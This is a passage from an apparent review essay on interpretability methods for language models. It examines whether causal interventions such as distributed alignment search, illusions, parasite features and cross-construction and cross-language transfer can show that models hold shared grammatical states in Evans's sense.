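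Another possible limit is to decide in advance which coordinates belong together and reject any map that mixes the groups. This can also be too strict. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with four variables, each 0 or 1, where the algorithm depends only on whether x1 differs from x2 and whether x3 differs from x4. A map that flips both x1 and x2 whenever x3 is 1 mixes the two groups, but it does no harm because flipping both values never changes whether they differ.

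### Comparing with cases that should fail

Instead of restricting the maps, an experimenter can measure how well they do on a task where success would not be evidence of grammatical knowledge. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed this for probes that predict a property of a word from a network's activations. They gave words arbitrary labels and trained probes to predict those too. If a probe learns arbitrary labels easily, its success in predicting parts of speech is weaker evidence that the network represents parts of speech.

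In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues adapted these control tasks to interventions so that they could compare distributed alignment search (DAS) fairly with other methods. The tasks are less useful for judging a single feature. A high control score shows that DAS can succeed without a matching mechanism in the network, but the network may still have the mechanism. For example, an experimenter may be able to steer a model to arbitrary words even if the model chooses verbs by the subject's number.

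Untrained networks provide another baseline. If a map scores as well on random weights as on trained ones, the map is probably supplying the algorithm. The most flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues tried failed this test. However, a trained network contains many directions that an untrained one may lack, such as directions for gender, number and topic. A map that wrongly combines two of these could score much better on the trained network, and the baseline would then make the result look genuine.

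A more demanding control uses a feature that the model has learned but should not use for the task. For example, we can test whether a subject's gender can be made to control the number of its verb. If it can, a similar success with the subject's number is weaker evidence than it seemed.

### Charging for complexity

A third approach permits complex maps but penalizes their complexity, so a more flexible map is justified only if it raises interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) substantially. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to set this trade-off between complexity and accuracy without assuming linearity.

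Researchers who use probes have a similar unresolved argument. Hewitt and Liang wanted probes that do well on real labels and badly on arbitrary ones, which tends to favour simple probes. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) recommended the best-performing probe, however complex, because they wanted to measure how much information the activations contain. Neither answer carries over directly to interventions, which are supposed to show what a network uses. A variable that only a complex map can extract may be useless to the network's last layer but available to an early layer, because the many layers after it can do the extracting. The right penalty for a map's complexity would therefore depend on the rest of the network as well as on the map.

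It is also unclear what to count when measuring a map's complexity. A rotation of 2,048 activations has about two million adjustable angles. The map that separates number from gender in the French example is non-linear, but we can state it in a sentence. If we count adjustable numbers, the rotation could rank as far more complex than the map that correctly describes the network.

### Illusions from dormant directions

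A swap can succeed by putting a network into a state it never enters on its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call one form of this an interpretability illusion. It arises when the swapped direction combines a disconnected direction, whose value differs between inputs but does not affect the output, with a dormant direction, whose value could change the output but is the same on every input.

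Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output normally comes from the third unit alone. Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5. Swapping the third unit gives the correct output, 5. But swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second swap also seems to show where the number is stored, although the first unit has no effect on the output and the second is normally 0.

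Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, where the task was again to predict which of two names comes next. They used DAS to look in two places for the variable that records whether the repeated name came first or second. One was the residual stream, a running total to which every component of the model adds its output. The other was the layer 8 MLP, a block of 3,072 neurons that earlier work had found to matter little for this task. The MLP adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect.

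The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the preference disappears on average.

| What the swap replaced | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, "disconnected" means disconnected from the three components that mainly carry out the task. The direction there hardly depends on its disconnected part, while the direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed. Copying the MLP's whole state, which should include any variable stored there, slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger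 effect. I think this is their best evidence, because it shows that the swap can work without anything the MLP has learned.

The finding also helps explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in places where a model did not seem to store them. Makelov and colleagues closely imitated such edits in several layers of GPT-2 XL by intervening on a single direction. When they removed the direction's disconnected part, almost none of the effect remained.

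### Are they really illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion" and show that the check for one can flag a direction that everyone accepts. In the network that copies a number, part of the third unit's direction is also disconnected, because some combined changes to the second and third units cancel out. Without that part, the swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

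The check does no better with the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory. Without its disconnected part, that direction gives 2.6, so it keeps more of its effect than the genuine one. Stretching each remaining direction to length 1 makes both swaps give 5, so the check still can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

Wu and colleagues argue that a faithful direction can have a large disconnected part because activations vary with the input in many directions, including some that later weights ignore. They add that a network computing x − x + x can be described as copying its input in two ways, and that both descriptions can be correct. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the toy network's hidden layer can make the suspect direction look like the genuine one. But they reply that in a real model this redescription would have to mix components that do different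 jobs, such as MLPs and the attention heads that move information between words.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The swap in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The percentages in the table can be large even when no answer changes. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the model's preference for that name, but the preference was tiny to begin with. Makelov and colleagues had argued, correctly, that one component can contribute to a decision without reversing it alone. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may support only the algorithm "give the source's answer" and may not work for any other pair.

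These objections weaken the evidence that illusions are common, and they show that finding a disconnected part is not enough to identify one. But they do not explain away the result with random weights. For Evans's criterion, whether we call a case an illusion matters less than whether the network relies on the state in ordinary use. A high score on swaps does not settle whether it does.

### Staying close to normal activations

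One response is to allow only swaps that leave the network in a normal state. Interchange interventions don't guarantee this. Geiger and colleagues note that these interventions restrict variables to values that occur on actual inputs, but two values that each occur on some input may never occur together.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). If we put the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They prove that some swap will produce a point outside the normal region unless the region is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also found unusual states after three common kinds of intervention in real models, including DAS.

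Many of these states are harmless, for example when the unusual part lies in directions that later layers ignore, but some are not. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a network with three hidden units puts an input in class A if any unit is active. Class A inputs activate the first unit or the second, and class B inputs activate none. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to the previous layer. For one of the two B inputs, this activates only the third unit, which no ordinary input activates. The answer changes to A as predicted, but by a route that the network does not use for ordinary inputs. A hidden route can also go unnoticed in the contexts an experimenter tests and change the answer in others.

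To make such routes less likely, Grant and colleagues add a penalty while DAS learns its map. If a swap should produce a state for "plural and feminine", the penalty grows with the distance between the swapped state and the average state for real inputs that are plural and feminine. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the swapped states more normal without lowering IIA. In artificial data, maps that produced more normal states also tended to work better on new classes.

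Grant and colleagues say that they have no principled way to identify harmful states, and that a smaller distance does not guarantee the absence of hidden routes. A strict ban on states that never occur naturally would also hide real mechanisms. In the network that interprets "not" by three routes, the routes agree on every ordinary sentence, so we can detect the left route only by making it disagree with the others.

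### Parasite features

The worst problem for this limit is a spurious swap that ends in a normal state. *Parasite Features* begins with a thought experiment of this kind. A language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are" is given one extra neuron that records the gender of the subject, with −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

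An absurd algorithm could use "is" for masculine subjects and "are" for feminine ones. Let g be the activation of the new neuron, and let n be the activation the model actually uses for number, with −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The model writes "is" if n is negative and "are" if it is positive. The pair (g, n) is (−1, −1) for "The man next to the counter" and (1, −1) for "The woman next to the counter".

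We can also describe these states with two new coordinates, u = g and v = n − g. This map is linear and invertible, since g = u and n = u + v. If we swap u from the sentence about the woman into the one about the man, u becomes 1 and v stays at 0. Converting back to g and n gives (1, 1), so the model writes "are". The opposite swap gives (−1, −3), so the model writes "is". Gender now seems to control the verb, although nothing in the model connects them.

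The coordinate u is a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two classes, with a steering direction, which changes the output. In Makelov and colleagues' illusion, the steering direction is dormant, but here the model uses it all the time. The state (1, 1) is feminine and plural, as it would be for "The women next to the counter", so a rule against abnormal states would not exclude this swap.

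### When can a linear map create one?

*Parasite Features* proves that such a map exists under fairly mild conditions. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, and call the positions along them the discriminative and steering coordinates. Let

- D be the least size of the discriminative coordinate on any input, with opposite signs for the two classes;
- W be the most that this coordinate varies within a class;
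- M be the greatest size of the steering coordinate on ordinary inputs;
- T be the threshold beyond which the steering coordinate settles the output, in either direction;
- E be the smallest gap between an ordinary state and a threshold.

Let λ be how far a swap moves the steering coordinate for each unit of difference in the discriminative one. A suitable map exists if some λ satisfies

(M + T) / 2D < λ < E / W.

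The left side ensures that a swap between classes carries even the most distant state past the threshold, and the right side ensures that small differences within a class do not. For example, if D is 0.9, W is 0.2, M is 1, T is 0.2 and E is 0.8, any λ between about 0.67 and 4 satisfies both sides, including the λ of 1 in the map with u and v. A similar condition applies to directions that are not perpendicular, if they are not parallel.

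The proof also requires the network's ordinary answers to match the algorithm's, because a swap within a class does not change the answer. The gender example fails this requirement, since the unaltered model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter".

Rotations are harder to exploit than other linear maps, but they do not rule parasites out. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it transfers at most half of the difference in g to n. The swap from the woman into the man then raises n from −1 to 0, which is not enough to produce "are". But if the gender neuron ranged from −3 to 3, the swap would raise n to 2, and the rotation would succeed. The theorem for rotations therefore requires D to be greater than M + T. It also requires the variation within classes along the two directions to add up to less than 2E.

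### Gender and verbs in a real model

Parasites can be found without adding a neuron to the network. *Parasite Features* trained a map on Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter model, to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. The map applies a rotation, then applies a linear map to two of the resulting coordinates and swaps one of them. In this implementation, the linear part adds only three parameters to the rotation, so a penalty on complexity would barely increase. The paper used 400 pairs of sentences for training and 50 others for testing.

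The map strongly shifted the model towards the verb that the absurd algorithm predicts, and did so more consistently across layers than a rotation alone. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best odds scores were 2.83 with the extra linear part and 2.03 without it. In GPT-2 Medium, they were 2.46 with it and 2.53 without it, so a rotation alone did just as well. The researchers suggest that the rotation may have found parasites too.

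To see how the map worked in Pythia, they moved sentences to many points in the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the model's preference changed. Masculine and feminine subjects separated along one diagonal, and the model's preference for singular or plural verbs changed along the perpendicular diagonal.

In genuine number agreement, by contrast, the singular sentences lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and the plural sentences lay in the region that produces plural verbs. One direction could therefore both distinguish the inputs and steer the output.

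Because of this difference, swapping both coordinates together should distinguish the two cases. If the agreement is genuine, the swap moves a singular sentence to where the plural sentences are, and the verb should change. With the parasite, a masculine sentence moves to where the feminine ones are, so the verb stays singular. In the thought experiment, swapping both g and n gives (1, −1), and the model outputs "is". Copying the whole MLP in GPT-2 exposed the illusion there in a similar way.

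### Does the network need the feature?

The second main experiment in *Parasite Features* concerns a variable that researchers had proposed, whereas nobody would seriously propose that gender controls the number of English verbs. An algorithm for addition could have a variable for whether to carry. To add 27 and 64, for example, we add 7 and 4 and carry one to the tens. If we replace that variable's value with the one from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81.

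Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but rotations had failed to find the carry variable. The map with the extra linear part found a subspace that seemed to contain it. But the same kind of map could also make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition turns a carry into a change of 7, so success with a change of 10 is poor evidence that the model has a carry variable in that subspace.

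When the researchers then removed (ablated) the two-dimensional subspace, the model's accuracy on the sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average. About 45% of these sums need a carry, so a model that had lost this information and always made the same guess about the carry could get at most about 55% right. The subspace can control the answer, but the model hardly needs it. The model may still represent the carry somewhere else, or non-linearly.

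It matters that they removed both dimensions. In the network that copies a number, setting the combined direction to zero makes the output 0, so the network seems to depend on that direction. But setting the direction to zero is the same as swapping in its value from the input 0, and it acts through the dormant unit as any other swap would. Setting the first two units to zero separately leaves the output correct.

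Ablation can also mislead because language models sometimes compensate for a missing component, so a small drop in performance does not prove that the model never used it. A variable may also be spread across several components. Wu and colleagues could control the position of the repeated name to some extent through the attention heads in GPT-2's layer 8 together, but not through any single head. Ablation may also cause errors by putting the network into an abnormal state rather than by removing a variable.

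### Why a parasite fails Evans's criterion

Evans required tacit knowledge to be a state that helps explain what a speaker ordinarily does. In the thought experiment, the gender neuron does not help explain why the model writes "is" or "are", because deleting it would not change any sentence. The activation n does help explain the verb, but in ordinary use it depends on the subject's number. The link from gender to number exists only in the alignment map and operates only when an experimenter uses the map to make a swap.

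The example also fails for a simpler reason: the model does not follow the absurd rule. A parasite would be harder to recognise if it appeared to implement a rule that fits the model's behaviour. Suppose a model chose verbs by looking up memorised phrases, but also had one direction that distinguishes singular from plural subjects and plays no part in choosing the verb, and another that steers the verb. A linear map could join the two directions, and the swaps would then suggest that a variable for the subject's number controls the verb. The model's answers would be right and the swaps would succeed, but no single state would explain the agreement.

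### The combination that comes closest

No single limit is enough, but several of them catch different mistakes. For a variable such as the subject's number, the closest approach to Evans's criterion would be to:

1. search in the residual stream with a rotation, and use a more flexible map only if the rotation fails;
2. repeat the search with random weights, and with features that should not matter, such as gender;
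3. check that the swapped states resemble those of real sentences with the predicted values, and that swapping the whole subspace also works;
4. remove the whole subspace and check that agreement fails wherever it depends on the subject's number, while other abilities survive.

These steps would reject the parasites in Pythia and Llama, but also some genuine mechanisms. A model with a spare copy of the variable could pass the swaps but fail the ablation step, because the spare would keep it working. The third step would reject the network with three routes for "not".

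More seriously for Evans, Network C would pass even though it stores a hundred sentences separately. At the layer of its object and condition units, every swap produces the state of some real sentence, and removing John's unit eliminates only the ten sentences about John. All four steps examine only the value this unit holds, so they miss the ten separate links that lead to it from sentences with *a*.

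## Does transfer between constructions and languages show a common cause?

To look for the common cause that Evans required, researchers can find a subspace using one kind of sentence and then swap the values in that subspace in another kind. Suppose distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction from embedded questions, as in "I know who the man liked". If swapping values along the same direction also controls whether the model expects a gap in "It was the boy that the man liked", one state may serve both constructions. A general rule for filler-gap dependencies would then describe the model better than a separate rule for each construction.

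### Other explanations of successful transfer

At least four other arrangements could produce the same result:

- Shared output words. If a full stop follows the gap in both constructions, the direction may simply make a full stop more likely.
- Shared vocabulary. Several constructions contain "who", so the direction may detect that word and not a displaced phrase. It could even be a parasite feature, which joins a word detector to an unrelated direction that steers the output.
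- A shared late steering direction. Near the end of its calculation, a model may represent "no object comes next" in the same way however it reached that prediction.
- Different components that write to the same subspace. Each construction may have its own mechanism, and these mechanisms may all deliver their results in the same place.

Two small networks show why transfer between constructions doesn't establish that they share a component. In both, a variable g is 1 if the network has detected a displaced phrase, and the later layers then predict no object after the verb. One network has a single detector that sets g for both questions and clefts (sentences such as "It was the boy that the man liked"). The other has a separate detector for each construction. A direction for g learned from questions controls the prediction for clefts in both networks. To tell the networks apart, we have to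 remove a detector. The network with one detector then fails on both constructions, and the network with two fails on only one.

The network with two detectors still has a common cause, though a narrower one, because the same later layers respond to g in every sentence. A grammar could likewise have a separate rule for introducing a displaced phrase in each construction and one general rule for gaps. Transfer could therefore support a general rule for gaps without showing that the model recognises all displaced phrases in the same way.

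### Seven English constructions

Boguraev and colleagues tested transfer between seven English constructions. In the table, the word after each arrow is the one the model should prefer next. The last column shows how often each construction occurs in a collection of 16,622 sentences from the web. That collection does not separate the two kinds of embedded question.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Occurrences |
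|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked → full stop | I know that the man liked → him | 308 for both kinds |
| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked → full stop | I wonder if the man liked → him | 308 for both kinds |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like → question mark | Did the man like → him | 82 |
| Restrictive relative clause | The boy who the man liked → was | The boy and the man liked → him | 504 |
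| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked → full stop | It was clear that the man liked → the boy | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked → was | That the man liked → it | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked → full stop | Actually, the man liked → the boy | 6 |

They used three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and learned a separate direction for each layer and position from the filler to the verb. In their main experiment, they learned directions from six constructions and tested them on the one left out. They also varied whether the displaced phrase referred to a person or a thing, since this changes "who" to "what" but should not change the sentence's structure.

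One control was subject-verb agreement across a similar distance, with no gap. The other was the choice between a full stop and "him" after verbs such as "ran" and "liked", which depends on the verb and involves no displaced phrase. In the single-clause sentences, transfer to new filler-gap constructions was significantly stronger at every position than transfer to either control.

Boguraev and colleagues fitted a regression to the odds scores. For the smallest model, its coefficients imply these averages:

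| Place of the swap | Familiar construction, same animacy | New construction, same animacy | Familiar construction, other animacy | New construction, other animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.04 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| "The" | 3.97 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 1.83 |
| Noun | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| Verb | 11.55 | 10.83 | 7.09 | 6.77 |

The scores are most impressive at the verb, where a new construction does almost as well as a familiar one and the difference is not statistically significant. But the rival explanations are also strongest there, because the model is about to choose its next word. Every construction shares at least one output word with the other six, so the construction left out never has entirely new output words.

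At this position, a direction that only favoured a full stop over "him" should also have worked on the control sentences with "ran" and "liked", but transfer to them was significantly weaker. A preference between output words therefore does not explain the whole score, though it may explain part of it.

Swaps at "the" are more informative because the word is the same in the base and the source, and the model still has to process a noun and a verb before the gap. A direction that works here must carry information about what came earlier, so it is unlikely to be just a late steering direction. New constructions with the same animacy score about 62% as high as familiar ones, which is good evidence that the constructions share some state, but not that they share all of it.

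The word "who" might explain some of this transfer, because five of the seven constructions contain it, but it is probably not the main explanation. If it were, embedded questions and relative clauses should have benefited most from directions learned on other constructions, but they benefited noticeably less than the rest.

The effect of animacy is harder to interpret. Replacing a person with a thing also changes "liked" to "built" and "him" to "it" in many test sentences. The drop from 10.83 to 6.77 at the verb could therefore reflect the different output words rather than a mechanism specific to people.

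### Why some constructions transfer better than others

Boguraev and colleagues also learned directions from one construction at a time. They call a construction a source if its direction works well on others, and a sink if directions from other constructions work well on it. Frequent constructions tended to be weak sinks and, less clearly, strong sources. The rare pseudo-cleft was an especially strong sink. The researchers suggest that a model develops robust mechanisms for frequent constructions and reuses them for similar but rarer constructions.

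Two exceptions fit the idea that similarity matters. Topicalization is as rare as the pseudo-cleft but was a weak sink, and it is the only construction classified as having a full phrase as its filler. Relative clauses are the most frequent of the seven constructions but were a weak source, and they are the only construction that attaches to a noun.

But part of the pattern of sources and sinks may come from dividing each direction's score by its score on the construction that supplied it. Suppose constructions X and Y share one state completely, but a successful swap scores 4 in X and 8 in Y because the model's predictions are firmer in Y. A direction from X then gets 8/4 = 2.00 on Y, while a direction from Y gets 4/8 = 0.50 on X. X looks like a source and Y like a sink, although both directions transfer perfectly. Dividing the score on Y by the score that Y's own direction gets there, and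 likewise for X, would avoid this.

The finding about similarity is more secure, because the regression behind it gives each construction its own baseline. A direction scores about 2.1 higher at "the" if both constructions attach to the same kind of phrase, or if neither attaches to anything. The gain is about 4.1 at the verb, but constructions that attach to a verb phrase also have a full stop as their next word, so shared outputs may contribute to that gain.

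### Which parts of the model do the work?

These experiments changed the residual stream, which combines the outputs of all components, so they could not show whether the same components were responsible in each construction. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) addressed this by swapping the whole outputs of individual attention heads and MLP blocks. This form of activation patching does not require learning a direction.

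The researchers used the same seven constructions with more varied vocabulary, including several fillers and output words for each. In Pythia 1B, the same three attention heads stood out across constructions, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9 (counting from 0). Scores in the residual stream at the final word also rose sharply around layer 7. The pattern suggests that early MLP blocks process the filler, the attention heads carry information about it to the verb, and later MLP blocks turn this into a prediction. The same heads stood out in 20 sentences from real text. A control task, completing "Paris is the capital of", involved a different pattern of components.

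Kumon and Yanaka also looked for a shared mechanism behind "any" and "ever". These words need a suitable context, such as a negative or a question, so "No student liked any" is a better beginning than "The student liked any". They compared eight such contexts and found no single mechanism. With "no", some of the important attention outputs came earlier than in other contexts. Conditionals and superlatives depended most on different components. This makes the finding about gaps more convincing, because the method does not find the same few heads in every grammatical task.

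Shared heads count against the idea that each construction has its own mechanism, but they do not prove that the same state passes through them. A head might carry one signal from "who" in a question and another from "the boy" in a cleft, and an intervention that copies its whole output would succeed in both cases. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to find the same direction in the head's output for both constructions.

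When Kumon and Yanaka applied DAS to individual heads, the results were closer to those of activation patching than when they applied it to the combined attention output. But throughout, DAS scores changed greatly on new sentence patterns with a separate vocabulary, while activation patching scores remained consistent. The learned directions apparently depended on features specific to the training sentences. DAS on heads also somewhat overstated the role of later layers, as we would expect if it sometimes found directions that steer the output.

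This weakens the evidence from the earlier experiment, whose test sentences shared more vocabulary with its training sentences. Some evidence for transfer remains, because activation patching, which does not depend on a learned direction, independently supports some sharing.

### Changing the shared heads

Another experiment comes closer to the evidence that Evans wanted. Kumon and Yanaka scaled the output of the three heads by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and measured how often the model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Scaling a head's output has the same effect as scaling the weights that write it to the residual stream, so this amounts to changing a standing state for every input.

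Strengthening the heads improved accuracy on most filler-gap patterns where there was room to improve, and weakening them usually reduced it. The effect extended to subject gaps, gaps after prepositions and longer dependencies, although the researchers had used only object gaps to find the heads. Changing the same heads thus altered performance on many related patterns, as one would expect if that performance had a common cause.

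The same change also improved subject-verb agreement when a phrase or clause came between the subject and the verb. It had no noticeable effect on several other kinds of syntax, including the rules for where "any" and "ever" can appear. The heads may therefore carry information across structural distance for more than one rule. In a similar experiment, a small Gemma model judged whether one sentence follows from another. Scaling several of its heads by 1.5 raised accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%, and scaling them by 0.8 lowered it to 51.6%. The gain is small, on a test designed to defeat shortcuts, but it also suggests that the heads have a broad function.

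Evans's criterion requires different axioms to correspond to different states. It can therefore accommodate a state that contributes to several rules only if the grammar has an axiom that covers what those rules have in common. Without such an axiom, the heads do not meet the criterion. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) located the units in seven models that responded most to 67 English syntactic phenomena. Different kinds of agreement, including subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement, used overlapping units. This raises a similar question, because the overlap could indicate a general state for agreement or units that take part in several separate mechanisms.

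### Learning from a smaller body of text

If two constructions depend on the same state, learning one should help with the other. Kumon and Yanaka compared versions of Pythia 1B saved during training. Scores in the residual stream for embedded questions were close to their final level by step 4,000, while scores for pseudo-clefts were still below their final level at step 10,000. The two constructions eventually relied on similar components, but the model did not acquire them together. Perhaps it had to learn separately that a pseudo-cleft contains a displaced phrase, even after it had a mechanism for gaps.

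Desai and Nair studied a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has encountered by the age of 12. They compared main-clause questions, which children hear often, with topicalization, which they rarely hear. By the end of this training, the odds scores were:

| Source of the direction | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
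| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Topicalization transferred better than questions, although the researchers had expected the opposite because questions are more frequent. The difference remains after adjusting for the constructions' different scores. The direction from topicalization reaches 74% of the score that questions get from their own direction, compared with 63% in the reverse case. The paper is inconsistent about whether the difference persists with further training.

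The scores rose from about 0.8 after one million words of training to about 3 after 10 million, and passed 8 only after around 50 million. Desai and Nair conclude that the model needs much more language than children do, since children show some sensitivity to these dependencies at around 18 months. Transfer was again stronger when animacy matched. Both constructions used the same lists of verbs and subject nouns, and punctuation always followed the gap, so this experiment does little to rule out shared vocabulary or shared outputs as explanations for the transfer.

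Desai and Nair also describe more direct evidence from acquisition. Howitt and colleagues (2024) found that adding examples of clefts or topicalization to the training data of LSTMs did not improve performance on other filler-gap constructions. Evans would expect it to improve if the LSTMs had a single state for all these constructions. The result may not hold for transformers, but the same experiment would be a good test of them.

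### When a sentence partly blocks the gap

Some sentences allow a gap only to a degree. People readily accept "What did she look down and see?" but not "What did she bake cookies and win?", although the two questions appear to have the same structure. Linguists call a structure that blocks a gap an island.

*Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) compares 25 language models with ratings from 442 people. It gives each model a licensing score for each of 33 verb combinations. The score measures how far the model shifts from expecting an object to expecting none when "what" replaces "that" in a sentence such as "I know that she looked down and saw". The correlation between these scores and people's ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across models.

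Boguraev and Mahowald then used DAS to learn directions from ordinary questions in three small models and tested those directions on the verb combinations. The directions worked better where the model's licensing score was higher. They conclude that these sentences use the ordinary mechanism for gaps, and that islands block it to varying degrees.

Part of this correlation is built into the measures. If a swap transferred everything that distinguishes the "what" sentence from the "that" sentence, its odds score would equal the licensing score. In GPT-2, the licensing score averages 6.75 for "looked down and saw" and 0.83 for "baked cookies and won", so even a complete swap would average only 0.83 on the cookie sentences. High scores on acceptable sentences are still evidence of a shared mechanism, but low scores on unacceptable sentences do not show whether that mechanism is blocked or absent.

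In another experiment, Boguraev and Mahowald looked for the blocking mechanism directly. They learned a direction that made unacceptable combinations behave more like acceptable ones, and tested it on held-out combinations. To control for the possibility that the method could produce whatever result it was trained to produce, they also trained directions with the expected outputs reversed and subtracted those directions' scores. Combinations of intermediate acceptability, which were not used in training, tended to lie between the extremes along the learned direction.

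This direction might track the choice of verbs rather than a grammatical distinction. A simple classifier could perfectly separate the acceptable and unacceptable training combinations using only the average word vectors of the first verb phrase. Among 100,000 fragments of other text that the researchers examined in GPT-2, "crept up and stolen" lay towards the acceptable end and "meat and bread" towards the unacceptable end. They suggest that the model distinguishes an "and" that links events from one that joins items, but acknowledge that simpler properties of the verbs could be responsible.

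A single state could produce graded behaviour, which matters for Evans's criterion. One state might signal a displaced phrase in every sentence, while another determines how strongly that signal affects the prediction. Weak transfer would then reflect the second state, and would not by itself mean that each construction had its own mechanism for gaps.

### Fifteen languages

Transfer between languages is a stronger test in one respect, because the correct output words usually differ. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested fifteen languages and four models with between one and 3.4 billion parameters. They studied three constructions:

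- number agreement in 12 languages, as in "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are";
- gender agreement in 13 languages, as in "James lied because he" and "Mary lied because she";
- filler-gap dependencies in seven languages, as in "I know what she saw" and "I know that she saw the".

Each direction was learned from one language and tested on the others. One control used the same sentences but measured the effect on unrelated words, such as "dog" and "give". Another tested the direction on a different construction. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than the effect in either control for every model, construction and position.

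The control with unrelated words rules out a direction that disturbs the model's predictions indiscriminately, but not one that specifically favours plural verbs. The researchers therefore added a test with new grammatical outputs, such as "has" and "have" in place of "is" and "are". Directions for number still transferred significantly better than the control with unrelated words in all 12 combinations of model and position. For filler-gap dependencies, only four of the 12 comparisons were significant. They attribute this partly to the small number of languages and the way they scaled the scores. They could not run this test for gender because no suitable alternative to "he" and "she" worked across languages.

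The evidence is therefore stronger for agreement than for filler-gap dependencies. Swaps at the subject are particularly useful because a preposition and another noun come between the subject and the verb. A direction that transfers from English to Bulgarian there is unlikely to be just a preference for particular verbs, since the two languages have different verbs and the model is not yet predicting one.

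Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues also found that transfer weakened as languages became less similar. They measured typological distance by comparing lists of syntactic features, then estimated how much the odds score changed for each increase of one standard deviation in distance:

| Construction | Earliest position | Middle position | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | −0.58 | −0.56 | −0.43 |
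| Gender agreement | −0.46 | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| Filler-gap dependency | −0.54 | −0.78 | −1.04 |

All nine effects are statistically significant. Being in the same language family had a less consistent effect. It improved transfer at some positions for agreement, but made no significant difference for filler-gap dependencies. Model size had no significant effect on transfer overall.

The researchers argue that this gradient counts against the simpler explanation that the directions merely match words with their translations. But typologically similar languages also share more related words and more of the word fragments that models use as input. The researchers found that these measures of similarity all correlate, and they had too few languages to separate their effects, so the gradient could come partly from shared vocabulary. Transfer between languages with different scripts also exceeded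 the controls, which is better evidence against that explanation.

In the one model whose training data could be examined, some languages were hubs, both supplying and receiving strong transfer. These hubs tended to be similar to many other languages in the sample. The amount of training text in a language mattered less, except for gender agreement, where the correlation was 0.72. These correlations are tentative because there were only seven to 13 languages for each construction. Uneven scoring does not seem to explain the hubs, because it could make a language appear to receive strong transfer but would not also make it a strong source.

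These experiments again changed the residual stream, so their results could also arise if each language had separate components that wrote to the same directions. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, examined individual attention heads for subject-verb agreement in 29 languages. They prompted models to conjugate a verb after a given pronoun, then copied in the output of one head at a time from a prompt with a different pronoun. The models used similar sets of heads for languages that mark agreement on the verb, and many of those heads also attended to similar parts of the prompt.

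Sharing was strongest when the researchers measured how much a head restored the contrast between two verb forms. Languages with little or no agreement showed less similarity to the others. English fell in between, and was closer to the languages with rich agreement when the subject was third-person singular, which is when English verbs take a special form.

This makes entirely separate mechanisms unlikely. But the comparison did not account for whether a head raised or lowered the probability of the correct form, so two languages could look similar even if a head had opposite effects in them. The prompts were also explicit requests for a conjugation, and answering them may involve different processes from producing agreement in ordinary sentences.

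Evidence about grammaticality in general is more mixed. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) used probes to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in six languages. Probes trained on one language sometimes worked on another, but in all five models they succeeded less often across languages than within one. Probes only read a model's activations, so these results do not show whether the models use the information shared across languages.

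### Can partial sharing satisfy Evans's criterion?

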